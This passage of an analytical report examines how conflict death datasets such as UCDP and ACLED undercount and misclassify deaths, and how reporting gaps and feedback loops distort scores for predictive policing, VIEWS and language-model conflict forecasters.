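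Sudan in 2025 probably resembles Ethiopia, because El Fasher accounts for most of the recorded deaths. allAfrica reports that the year's toll could be as high as 100,000. On average, coders don't expect an undercount for an event as large as El Fasher. The 100,000 therefore presumably comes from the curve's long upper tail and from corrections to the smaller events, and it isn't the most likely toll.

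### What coders' beliefs can validate

The model covers only documented events, so the number of people killed in Sudan could be higher than 100,000. The coders told Vesco and colleagues that they could not estimate deaths in events that nobody reported.

The coders are a reliable source on how UCDP turns reports of documented events into numbers. They said that they often know of more deaths than they can document to UCDP's standard, and that the true toll is usually closer to the high estimate than to the best estimate. This is useful evidence that UCDP's rules are cautious, but much weaker evidence of how many people died, because coders rarely learn the true toll and so can seldom correct their impressions.

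The model's own test can't fill this gap. Vesco and colleagues left out one coder at a time and checked how well the model reproduced that coder's answers. This measures agreement among colleagues who have the same training and discuss difficult cases at weekly meetings. If they all underestimate how often massacres reported as small were actually larger, the model will pass the test and still be wrong. A more demanding test would use events whose victims investigators later identified by name and check whether the model's 90% ranges contained the true toll about 90% of the time.

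The ranges for very large events are especially uncertain. Only two of the 19 surveyed counts, 10,000 and 100,000, were above 2,001, so the curve for 60,000 depends on what 13 people said about those two. They answered more than two years before El Fasher fell, so their answers reflect a general view of enormous death tolls, not the quality of Yale's evidence.

Vesco and colleagues also left information quality out of the final model. Including it made little difference to the fit, and leaving it out spares users from rating every event. The model therefore gives 20 recorded deaths in a city full of reporters the same range as 20 recorded deaths behind a communications blackout. Ethiopia's wide range comes from its one huge entry, not its poor news coverage. Ignoring information quality is a serious limitation for places that few reporters reach, but the model is still an improvement on treating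 each recorded toll as exact.

### Who counts as a target

Datasets can also record the same number of deaths but attribute them to different kinds of violence. UCDP classifies each event as state-based conflict (fighting that involves a government), non-state conflict (fighting between other organised groups) or one-sided violence (deliberate attacks on civilians by a government or an organised group). Deaths from bombardment, including civilian deaths, usually count as battle-related unless the coders conclude that the attackers deliberately targeted civilians.

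*The uncounted dead* (2025) argues that this practice favours governments. States own most of the aircraft and heavy artillery, and they often control access to the places they bomb. A government can say it was aiming at fighters, and a cautious coder who can't show otherwise will record the dead civilians as incidental. The article uses evidence from Sri Lanka and Ethiopia to argue that UCDP consistently classifies civilian killings by governments this way. Rebels who shoot villagers at close range leave much less doubt about their intent, so their killings are more likely to count as one-sided violence.

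The objection is more about how UCDP categorizes deaths than how many it counts. UCDP's data includes civilians killed by government bombing, but its one-sided violence file leaves them out. A model trained only on that file to predict attacks on civilians could identify rebels as the main danger, even in a war where air strikes kill more people.

Other sources lend the argument some support. Gibilisco and Steinberg note that air strikes are particularly difficult to attribute. In their formal model, governments under-report their abuses more, relative to non-governmental organisations, when investigations cost those organisations more. The problem may also be growing. AFP reports that the UN attributed nearly three quarters of the civilian deaths it verified in Sudan in 2026 to drones. It is often impossible to tell from a news report whether a drone crew was aiming at a market or at a fighter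 inside it.

UCDP does not seem to have replied to this article. In the earlier dispute with ACLED's researchers, Öberg defended the categories by pointing out that all three contain civilian deaths and that UCDP documents this. That answers the claim that the bombed civilians are missing from the dataset, but not the charge that doubtful cases tend to end up in the category that suits governments. UCDP could reduce the problem by recording intent as "unknown" when the sources don't establish it. It already does something similar in Mexico, where it counts most of the dead without classifying them as civilians or gang members, because it can't tell which they were.

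### Using one dataset to judge another

Mexico was the first example in the dispute over whether one dataset can be used to judge another. Clionadh Raleigh, Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke, whose use of ACLED as a baseline drew Öberg's objection, reported in 2023 that ACLED had recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021 and UCDP only 28. They blamed UCDP's definitions, which exclude killings by unnamed groups, because cartels often kill through unnamed gangs. They argued that violence changes form, so a project that keeps its original definition will miss new kinds of conflict. They thought a broad definition and a wide range of local sources would give a more accurate picture.

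Öberg replied that the 28 deaths were only those in UCDP's one-sided category. Across one-sided and non-state violence, UCDP had recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year. It identified 110 of the victims as civilians and 262 as gang members, and listed the rest as unknown. ACLED's civilian deaths made up 81% of its Mexican total, which implies about 8,320 deaths overall, less than half of UCDP's number, even though UCDP uses the narrower definition. The disagreement was over whether anyone could tell which of the dead were civilians.

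Öberg found a similar error in Raleigh, Kishi and Linke's example of the Pokot militia in Kenya. They wrote that UCDP had left the group out, while ACLED had registered over 600 deaths involving it between 1997 and 2020. UCDP in fact lists nine conflicts between the Pokot and other ethnic groups over those years, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED.

Öberg argues that a dataset's validity depends on what it sets out to measure. UCDP sets out to measure three kinds of deadly organised violence, so it isn't a flaw that it omits riots or records fewer events than a project with a wider remit. If the definition changed over time, it would also be impossible to tell whether violence had risen or fallen. Raleigh, Kishi and Linke have a point that a fixed definition can miss something people care about, as when unnamed gunmen commit most of the killing. That is a reason to choose a different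 dataset for a particular question, but it doesn't make ACLED's figures the true ones.

The same caution applies to Öberg's counterexamples. UCDP's higher tolls for Mexico and the Pokot refute the claim that its rules exclude those deaths, but a higher count isn't necessarily more accurate, since it could include deaths that were counted twice or were unrelated to organised violence. Öberg also criticises ACLED's review of 2022 for leaving Ethiopia's war with Tigrayan forces off its list of the deadliest conflicts, when UCDP had recorded over 162,000 deaths there. A difference that large suggests ACLED missed something important, but UCDP's figure for Ethiopia, like its figure for El Fasher, relies heavily on very large aggregate estimates.

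A fairer test compares a dataset with the records of observers who were in the area for other reasons. Öberg cites one such study from Darfur, where Croicu and Eck compared ACLED's records of troop movements with the UN peacekeeping mission's records and found no overlap. This suggests that ACLED's coverage of non-violent events, which UCDP does not try to record, is poor, but it provides little evidence about how well either project counts deaths.

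Öberg submitted the reply to the journal that had published the original comparison. Öberg says that both reviewers recommended publication, but that the editor declined because the reply did not challenge the article's core premises or conclusion. Until October 2023, ACLED's terms of use barred people from using its data in ways that might "harm" or "defame" the organisation, which Öberg believes discouraged serious criticism.

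Öberg and Yilmaz later re-examined the same cases in *Measurement issues in conflict event data* and concluded that the differences came mainly from secondary coding rules, standards for evaluating sources and the original article's misreading of UCDP's data. The choice of sources and the minimum number of deaths mattered much less. Öberg and Yilmaz both work on UCDP's data, but the El Fasher case supports their conclusion. Both projects had access to Yale's estimate, but only one entered it in full, which largely explains why their totals for Sudan differ by more than 50,000 deaths.

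## How do missing labels distort a model's score?

If attacks go unrecorded for reasons unrelated to a model's warnings, the model's measured precision will be too low, but its measured recall can still be accurate. If the chance of recording an attack varies between regions, both measures can be wrong, and a worse model can outscore a better one.

### One reporting probability everywhere

Suppose N attacks happen, a model flags T of them, and it also raises F false alarms. Its true recall is T/N and its true precision is T/(T + F). Now suppose each attack has the same reporting probability, r, whether or not the model flagged it, and that the dataset contains no false reports. On average the dataset will then contain rN attacks, of which the model flagged rT. The other (1 − r)T correct warnings will look like false alarms. This gives

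measured recall = rT ÷ rN = true recall

measured precision = rT ÷ (T + F) = r × true precision.

r cancels out of recall because the counts of flagged and missed attacks shrink in the same proportion, but it remains in precision because the number of warnings doesn't depend on how many attacks are recorded. The model that issued 60 warnings in 1,000 district-months had a measured precision of 67%. If only 80% of attacks entered the dataset, its true precision was 83%, and half of its 20 apparent false alarms were real attacks. Measured precision also cannot exceed r, so where 30% of attacks enter the dataset, even a perfect forecaster would have a measured precision of about 30%.

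Machine-learning researchers study this situation as positive-unlabelled learning, in which some positive cases have labels and every other case could be positive or negative. Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, estimate a model's scores on the assumption that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. Under that assumption, as Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, explain, analysts can estimate recall directly from the labelled cases. Precision also requires α, the true share of positives among all cases:

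precision = α × recall ÷ share of cases flagged.

Estimating α means estimating how many attacks went unrecorded, which requires further assumptions. The random-sample assumption is also often false, as *PUe* (2026) notes in proposing a training method for biased labels.

### Two regions, two models

Regions A and B each have 100 real attacks. Reporters cover A better than B, so the dataset includes 90% of the attacks in A and 30% of those in B. Models X and Y each raise 20 false alarms per region.

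| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks flagged in A | 80 | 50 |
| Real attacks flagged in B | 20 | 60 |
| Recorded attacks flagged, of 120 | 72 + 6 = 78 | 45 + 18 = 63 |
| Measured recall | 0.65 | 0.525 |
| True recall | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Measured precision | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| True precision | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Y is better on both measures, but X scores higher on both. If Σ means a sum over the regions, the formulas become

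measured recall = Σ rT ÷ Σ rN

measured precision = Σ rT ÷ Σ (T + F).

Region A has half of the real attacks but 90 of the 120 recorded ones, so it counts three times as much as B towards measured recall. This overstates the recall of X, which does well in A. Combining recall and precision into an F1 score doesn't correct this. X's measured F1 of 0.60 is close to its true value of 0.59, but only because its overstated recall offsets its understated precision. Y's measured F1 is 0.47, well below its true value of 0.63.

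Scoring recall separately by region repairs the ranking, because r is constant within each region and cancels again:

| | X in A | X in B | Y in A | Y in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured recall | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| True recall | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Measured precision | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True precision | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Since the two regions have equally many real attacks, a simple average of the regional recalls gives the correct overall recalls, 0.50 for X and 0.55 for Y. In practice an analyst wouldn't know that the regions were equally violent. Y has the better overall recall if more than about 43% of the real attacks are in B, so the choice of model depends on the analyst's estimate of that share. Only 25% of the recorded attacks are in B, and an analyst who relied on that figure would choose X. Regional recalls are also less precise because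 they are based on fewer events. With only 30 recorded attacks in B, Y's recall there has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Measured precision in B is still far below true precision for both models. It ranks the two models correctly within B, because the same r multiplies both figures, but comparisons between regions are misleading. Y's warnings are slightly more reliable in B than in A, yet in B they appear to be wrong more than three-quarters of the time. An aid agency that trusted these figures might stop acting on warnings in the region where it has the least other information.

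### Attacks that are easier to record and to predict

Regional scoring works only if, within a region, an attack the model flagged is as likely to enter the dataset as one the model missed. Large attacks can violate this condition because journalists are more likely to report them and they may also be easier to predict.

Take the earlier region with 200 small attacks and 20 massacres, of which 60 and 18 enter the dataset. A model that flags all 20 massacres and 40 of the small attacks has a true recall of 60/220, or 27%. On average, the recorded attacks that it flagged will be 18 massacres and 12 small attacks, so its measured recall is 30/78, or 38%. The general rule is

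measured recall = true recall × (reporting probability of flagged attacks ÷ reporting probability of all attacks)

measured precision = true precision × reporting probability of flagged attacks.

Here flagged attacks have a 50% chance of being reported, against 35% for all attacks, so measured recall is about 1.4 times too high. Splitting the recorded attacks by size would give the right recall for massacres and for small attacks, but combining the two into an overall figure would again require the true number of each. Splitting by size also wouldn't correct for unrecorded factors that affect reporting, such as which villages reporters already visit. A forecaster that relies on past recorded attacks may tend to flag those villages, whatever the size of the next attack.

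Measured recall can also be too low if the model is better at flagging unrecorded attacks than recorded ones. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) prove that when the only label errors are missing positives, measured precision is never above true precision, but measured recall can be too high or too low. If the data also contain false reports, measured precision could exceed true precision.

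Fogliato and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers had tested it for racial bias using rearrests, which leave out offences that never led to an arrest. For simplicity, Fogliato and colleagues treated the records of black defendants as complete and asked what would follow if white defendants had in fact reoffended equally often. For most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders between high and low risk scores, the racial gaps in error rates grew, though one might expect them to disappear. They couldn't tell from the data which distribution was right.

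### Training on the same records

A model trained on the records of regions A and B would learn that A is three times as violent as B. Testing it on later records from the same dataset wouldn't expose the mistake if those records had the same gaps, because they would be wrong in the same way as the model's predictions.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, measured this kind of training error in a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. In a survey of about 10,000 residents, the share of crime victims who said they had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched the survey, deleted the unreported ones, and trained a model on the rest. Each day the model chose 50 "hot spots", the one-kilometre-wide squares with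 the highest predicted crime.

Usaquén had the highest rate of victimisation in the survey and the lowest rate of reporting. The model gave it only 20.4% as many hot spots as it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126.1% as many as it should have had. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. A simple moving average gave much the same results, so the distortion came more from the data than from the type of model. Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but often put them in the wrong squares.

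### When predictions decide where people look

In that simulation, the predictions did not affect which crimes entered the records. Police forces that send patrols to predicted hot spots can create a feedback loop. The patrols observe crimes there, the crimes enter the database, and the next version of the model predicts even more crime in the same places.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) demonstrated a feedback loop using drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere, although estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. Lum and Isaac ran the police data through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions, and found that it would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate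 of white residents. They then simulated a year of policing, assuming that extra policing would raise observed crime in targeted places by 20% and adding those crimes to the data each day. The algorithm's predictions became increasingly concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

PredPol's algorithm adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains that this causes problems because seismographs detect earthquakes wherever they happen, while crime data depend on where a limited number of officers go.

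Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that the loop can run away even if officers record crime without error wherever they go. They imagined an urn containing red balls for one region and black balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching region and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in the first region and 11% in the second. A fair division would send the officer to the second region on about 52% of days. In the urn model, the second region's share of visits eventually approaches 100%, because the region with slightly more crime per visit also gains more visits. If the two rates are equal, the final division is random and depends on how many balls of each colour the urn started with.

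Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, so counting them greatly weakens the loop. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the officer in the second region on about 54% of days, close to the correct 52%. But this assumes that residents report the same share of crimes in every region, which the Bogotá survey contradicts. Ensign and colleagues also remove the loop by discarding more of the discovered crimes from heavily patrolled regions, a form of reweighting. This works because the police know where they sent their officers, but conflict datasets have no comparable record of where reporters and monitors were.

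PredPol objected that it did not use arrests or predict drug crime, and The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac did not examine any of the company's predictions. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG, that the Oakland data included crime reports that had not led to arrests, and that the feedback loop would make even initially representative data unrepresentative. That is true if patrols find extra crime, but how much they find varies. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. The trial's 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only four arrests, so a loop driven by arrests would have been very weak there.

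A newer simulation study, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), compared PredPol's algorithm with simpler hot-spot methods over 300 days in Baltimore. All the methods developed feedback loops. Patrols guided by PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of eight scenarios, but on the last day a method that used a year of past crimes was ahead in six. In some scenarios the bias led to heavier policing of white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result. The study had to treat Baltimore's recorded crimes as the real ones, so it leaves out any bias already in those records.

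### Scoring a model on labels it helped create

Current research separates two effects of predictions that the policing debate often mixed together. A prediction can change what happens (performative prediction), as when a patrol deters a burglary or a warning leads soldiers to protect a village. It can also change which outcomes people observe, which produces selective labels. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) includes validation data as well as training data in its definition of a model feedback loop. This matters for scoring because developers use validation data to judge the model.

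The second effect can ruin a model without the first. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a deliberately extreme example. All of a lender's applicants would repay; 90% belong to one group and 10% to another. The lender's very simple model can either treat the groups alike or favour the smaller one. With repayment records for every applicant, retraining would lead the model to treat the groups alike. But if the model starts out even slightly in favour of the smaller group, the lender accepts only that group and sees only its repayments. Retraining then pushes the preference as far as it can go. The model scores perfectly on the loans made, even though it is wrong about the 90% of applicants who were rejected.

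They also simulated 400 rounds of lending with more realistic credit data. Adding labels from earlier rounds barely improved on training with only the latest accepted applicants, presumably because the earlier labels had much the same gaps. A method that allowed for the worst plausible outcomes among rejected applicants stayed much closer to a model trained on every label. Its guarantee depends on another identifying assumption, a limit on how sharply the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants. The accepted cases alone can't reveal that limit.

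The same thing can happen in the two-region example. Suppose an aid agency adopts model X and sends monitors to check every warning, so that every attack X flags enters the dataset. The attacks it misses still have a 90% chance of being recorded in one region and a 30% chance in the other. The dataset will then contain all 100 flagged attacks and 42 of the missed ones. X's measured recall will be 70%, although its true recall is still 50%. Its measured precision will be correct, at 71%, because the monitors have checked every warning. Checking warnings is therefore a good way to measure precision but not recall.

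If the agency took those monitors from everywhere else, and no other attack entered the dataset, X's measured recall would reach 100%. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo prove a similar result in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) for equality of opportunity, a fairness test that compares recall between groups. If a lender applies the test only to accepted applicants, every creditworthy person in the data has a loan, so both groups have a recall of 100% and the measured gap is always zero.

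These results show that feedback can distort a score, but the size of the effect in conflict data depends on how much forecasts influence where monitors go. If they do influence it, the effect on training could be worse than in lending. A lender knows which applicants it turned away and can treat their labels as missing. In conflict data, missing labels look like zeros, so a retrained forecaster would learn that the places it failed to flag were peaceful.

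## How do AI conflict forecasters perform where coverage is thin?

Published scores for conflict forecasters usually average over many countries, so they don't show whether a system does worse where few reporters work. A July 2026 study separates well-covered from poorly covered countries, but its conclusions go further than its results support.

### One record for training and scoring

Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the best-known forecaster, VIEWS (the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System). It forecasts monthly conflict deaths by country and, in Africa and the Middle East, by 55-kilometre grid cell. Governments and United Nations bodies increasingly use such forecasts to plan for humanitarian crises.

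*The Currents of Conflict* (Von der Maase, 2025) describes how the VIEWS team built an early version of VIEWS. They trained models on data from 1990 to 2011, tuned them on 2012 to 2014 and tested them on 2015 to 2017. The label for each cell and month was whether UCDP had recorded at least one death there from fighting that involved a government. The inputs covered geography, politics and the economy, but past conflict was consistently the strongest predictor.

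Models that use only past conflict data can forecast about as well as models with more inputs. Von der Maase's model used only UCDP's earlier death counts, yet it outperformed a VIEWS model that used all of the system's inputs and came close to the system's best combination of models. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports a similar result for HydraNet, a neural network that used only past conflict data and outperformed the 2020 version of VIEWS on all three of UCDP's types of violence.

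These results are impressive, but the inputs and the labels come from the same dataset, so testing on later records can't expose gaps in coverage that persist. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), who entered a recent VIEWS competition, acknowledge in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that reporting biases affect both the inputs and the labels.

Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, set out that competition's rules. Thirteen teams forecast the number of deaths "as reported by" UCDP, and they had to give a probability for each possible toll. The record shows zero deaths in 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score:

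CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the recorded toll, F(x) is the forecast probability that the toll is at most x, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better.

Hegre and colleagues illustrate how unreported deaths can distort scores with two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. If UCDP records 101 deaths, A scores 81.81 and B scores 30, where lower is better. If the same 101 people die but nobody reports it, UCDP records zero. B still scores 30, but A scores 1.01 and wins despite having given a much lower probability of deaths.

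### Language models in 22 countries

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked whether large language models forecast worse in countries that the English-language media neglect. Nemkova measured media attention by dividing the number of conflict-related articles in GDELT by the number of events in ACLED, using data from January 2020 to February 2026. The ratio ranged from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Ukraine had about 1.1 million articles but a ratio of only 4.2, because ACLED recorded so many events there.

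The two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, had to predict whether ACLED's count of deaths over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of its recent level. The test set had 660 cases (30 months for each of 22 countries), and 132 of them were escalations. In the first experiment, the models received only the country's name and the dates.

Nemkova compared them with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, trained on 968 earlier cases. Its eleven inputs described the preceding weeks and included total deaths, the number of events, the deadliest single event and whether deaths had risen in the last 14 days. The country was not an input. Nemkova also compared them with two even simpler rules. One always predicted escalation, and the other ("persistence") predicted it only if deaths in the last 14 days were more than 1.3 times those in the 14 days before.

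In the second experiment, the language models also received ACLED's event counts for three earlier months. The F1 scores were:

| | Up to 2 articles per event | 2 to 10 | Over 10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 7 | 11 | 4 | 22 |
| Escalations / cases | 53 / 210 | 74 / 330 | 5 / 120 | 132 / 660 |
| Always predict escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Persistence | 0.362 | 0.273 | 0.231 | – |
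| Regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the most-covered countries, so it missed all five that occurred there. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories rather than forecast, that event counts make their predictions worse where coverage is thin, and that people in neglected wars therefore receive a different kind of AI.

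### Do the scores support the conclusions?

The claim that the models categorise countries holds up well for Llama. The per-country results imply that it gave the same answer for all 30 months in 18 of the 22 countries. Those 18 include Ukraine and Israel, the most-covered country, and Llama predicted escalation in both every month. Its tendency to repeat one answer therefore does not seem to depend much on media coverage.

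This result is also unsurprising, given how little information the models had. The test months ran from about September 2023 to February 2026, and both models came out in 2024, so for most of those months they had only a country and a date to go on. A human expert in that position could do little more than judge how violent the country usually is. The first experiment shows that general knowledge is no substitute for current information, but it reveals little about how well the models reason.

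Comparing F1 across the columns is also misleading, because escalations made up 25% of cases in the least-covered countries and only 4% in the most-covered ones. Always predicting escalation therefore scores 0.403 in the least-covered countries and 0.080 in the most-covered. The regression beats this rule by 0.29 in the most-covered countries and 0.04 in the middle group, but only matches it in the least-covered ones. This undercuts Nemkova's conclusion that the regression works equally well everywhere, which was based on finding almost no correlation between its F1 and media attention.

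The results for the most-covered group are also weak evidence. Four of its five escalations were in Iran and one was in Israel. The other two countries, Belarus and Poland, had none, which a model can easily predict from data showing almost no recent deaths.

The regression's precision and recall imply that it issued 117 warnings in the least-covered group, 34 of them correct. Picking 117 of the 210 cases at random would have given about 30 correct warnings, so the difference could easily be luck. In the middle group it also issued 117 warnings, and 39 were correct, compared with about 26 expected by chance, which is better evidence of skill. In this study, neither the language models nor the regression clearly worked where coverage was thinnest.

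The second experiment is closer to how someone would really use a language model, but its comparison with the regression was unfair. The regression had death tolls from the weeks just before the forecast. The language models had three monthly event counts from before those weeks and no death tolls, although the label was about deaths. Nemkova nevertheless describes the regression as using the same ACLED data as the language models. The regression was also trained on hundreds of labelled cases, while the language models were given none. Nemkova concedes that richer evidence might have helped the language models.

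Even the harm from event counts is less clear than it looks from the F1 scores. In the least-covered countries, the counts cut Llama's warnings from 210 to 70 and raised its precision from 25% to 30%, slightly above the regression's 29%. Llama's F1 fell because it missed more escalations. In Myanmar, the least-covered country, the counts raised F1 from 0.18 to 0.50 for Llama and to 0.75 for GPT-4o, though Myanmar had only three escalations. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, both models went from catching most or all of the seven escalations to catching none.

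In a follow-up study, the results depended heavily on the prompt. Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave the same two models much fuller evidence on five countries, including ACLED statistics and forecasts from two machine-learning models, and asked about the next 14 days. With a single prompt, Llama predicted none of Myanmar's escalations, the opposite of its earlier behaviour. When it also had to name its main source of uncertainty and follow an instruction matched to that source, its F1 for Myanmar rose to 0.35. Its overall F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.38, but always predicting escalation would have scored about 0.35 on those cases, so even the improved version was barely useful.

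### What the coverage groups measure

All of these labels come from ACLED. Nemkova argues that thin ACLED data can't explain the language models' failures, because the regression did not fail on the same data. But ACLED supplied both the regression's training data and its test labels, so gaps that persisted across both would not have lowered its score.

The attention ratio also does not measure how complete ACLED's data is. The ratio divides by ACLED's event count, so a country looks less covered when ACLED finds more events. Adding the outlet Khit Thit Media, with its 15,000 events, made Myanmar's labels more complete but lowered the country's ratio. A country where both journalists and ACLED miss most of the violence could fall in the middle group. Sudan is in that group, and the test period includes the killings in El Fasher, most of which ACLED's data appears to leave out.

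Nemkova recommends that researchers routinely report scores by coverage group, which is a good idea and takes almost no extra work. The scores would be more informative if researchers also reported the share of escalations in each group, as Nemkova does, and compared each model with the always-escalate rule within each group. Grouping countries by how well the label source itself covers them would be better still, but it is harder because nobody publishes ACLED's reporting probability by country.

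### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B are several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison by coverage group with models from 2026. The nearest result is in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), which describes a forecasting agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent searches the web, keeps a written summary of the evidence and updates a probability as it goes. Murphy tested it on ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark that, according to Epoch AI, generates some of its questions automatically from databases such as ACLED.

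Forty of the test questions came from ACLED. Half were about whether a country's count of some type of event, or of deaths, would rise above its recent average, and the answer was yes for five of them. The other half were about whether the count would exceed ten times that average, including one about deaths in Finland, and the answer was no for all of them. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 35 of the 40, and Murphy notes that every method did quite well because the questions were so easy.

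Murphy did not break down the results by media coverage, and forty questions with five positive answers would be too few to do so. Questions like these also make "no" easier to get right where reporters are absent, because a rise that nobody records is scored as "no". The agent had no access to ACLED's data and relied on web searches, which presumably find less about wars that journalists neglect. A stronger model with a search tool may make far better use of the available news, but gaps in coverage would still limit it.

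Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, tested an even newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on the different task of sorting terrorist incidents by type of attack. Models that do this well could help dataset teams process reports faster, but the task only covers incidents that someone has already recorded.

### When a relative label goes wrong

Nemkova's label has one real advantage over a death count, which is that steady under-reporting largely cancels out. If deaths rise from D₁ to D₂ and the share of deaths recorded goes from r₁ to r₂, then

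recorded rise = (r₂D₂) ÷ (r₁D₁) = true rise × (r₂ ÷ r₁).

If ACLED records half of all deaths in both periods, r₂ ÷ r₁ is 1 and the label is correct. A forecaster that predicts the death count itself, as VIEWS does, would learn to predict half the true toll. The relative label fails when reporting changes at the same time as the violence:

| | True deaths | Share recorded | Recorded deaths | Label |
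|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady reporting | 100 → 200 | 50% → 50% | 50 → 100 | Escalation (correct) |
| Blackout begins | 100 → 200 | 50% → 20% | 50 → 40 | No escalation (wrong) |
| Blackout ends | 200 → 120 | 20% → 50% | 40 → 60 | Escalation (wrong) |
| New local source | 100 → 100 | 50% → 75% | 50 → 75 | Escalation (wrong) |

In the second row, actual deaths double while recorded deaths fall by 20%. With reporting down that much, actual deaths would have to more than triple before the label changed to "escalation". Below that threshold, a correct warning of escalation would count as a false alarm. Armies and militias often cut communications before or during an assault, so these errors are likely to cluster around the events that are most important to predict.

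If the blackout continues, later labels become accurate again because the reporting share is equally low in both periods. Relative labels are therefore wrong mainly when access changes, whereas death counts stay too low for as long as the blackout lasts.

Even with steady reporting, the cancellation works only on average. If violence is constant at about ten deaths a fortnight and ACLED records 30% of them, the recorded count will hover around three. A chance move from three to four is a 33% rise, enough to count as an escalation. Small counts produce many such false labels, which no forecaster could predict. This could be one reason scores are poor in some thinly covered countries, although nobody has measured how much it contributes.

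### Late reports and lost reports

Reporting also drops in the most recent part of a dataset that is still being updated. Razakason and colleagues saw ACLED's African count for one week in June 2024 rise from 445 to 870 in a later download. If violence had been steady, the first download would have made it appear to fall by about half.

Incomplete recent counts are a particular problem for a regression like Nemkova's, because several of its inputs describe the last few weeks. Nemkova does not mention using archived downloads, so the regression was presumably tested on counts that ACLED had since completed. A forecaster working at the time would have had the incomplete counts and might have done worse. The VIEWS competition reduced the problem by making teams forecast from data that ended about three months before the first month they had to predict.

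Analysts can correct for late reports by nowcasting, which means estimating the final count for a recent period from the part that has arrived. Epidemiologists used it widely for COVID-19. The analyst first works out from past data what share of the events that are eventually recorded has arrived after d weeks, F(d), and then divides:

estimated final count = count so far ÷ F(d).

An analyst who knew in June 2024 that about half of events had usually been recorded by that stage would have doubled 445 to 890, close to the later figure of 870.

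The analyst needs a series of old downloads to find F(d). ACLED timestamps each event but overwrites the timestamp whenever anyone edits the entry, so the current dataset does not show when an event first appeared. Razakason and colleagues saved the data every Sunday for almost a year, then modelled the chance that an event appears in a given week if it hasn't appeared already. If that chance were 30% in the first week, 20% in the second and 10% in the third, F(3) would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%.

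Razakason and colleagues found that no single F(d) would work for the whole of Africa. In Sudan, most reports came in the first five weeks, with a second wave after about week 15. In Cameroon, the chance of an event appearing peaked at around week 13. A correction based on Sudan would make recent weeks in Cameroon look far too peaceful. Reports of protests tended to arrive quickly, while reports of battles and attacks on civilians were slower once the model allowed for differences between countries. The researchers describe these patterns as groundwork for nowcasting and have not yet built a nowcast.

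Some events are added to the data so late that no model of normal delays would predict them. Of the events that ACLED added during the study, about 84% appeared within 20 weeks of happening and 90% within 100 weeks. Much of the remainder came in large batches. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events from South Sudan that were more than 40 weeks old, all from one source. Razakason and colleagues reasonably left the largest batches out of their models, but until that day, people using the data could not have distinguished those events from events that nobody had reported.

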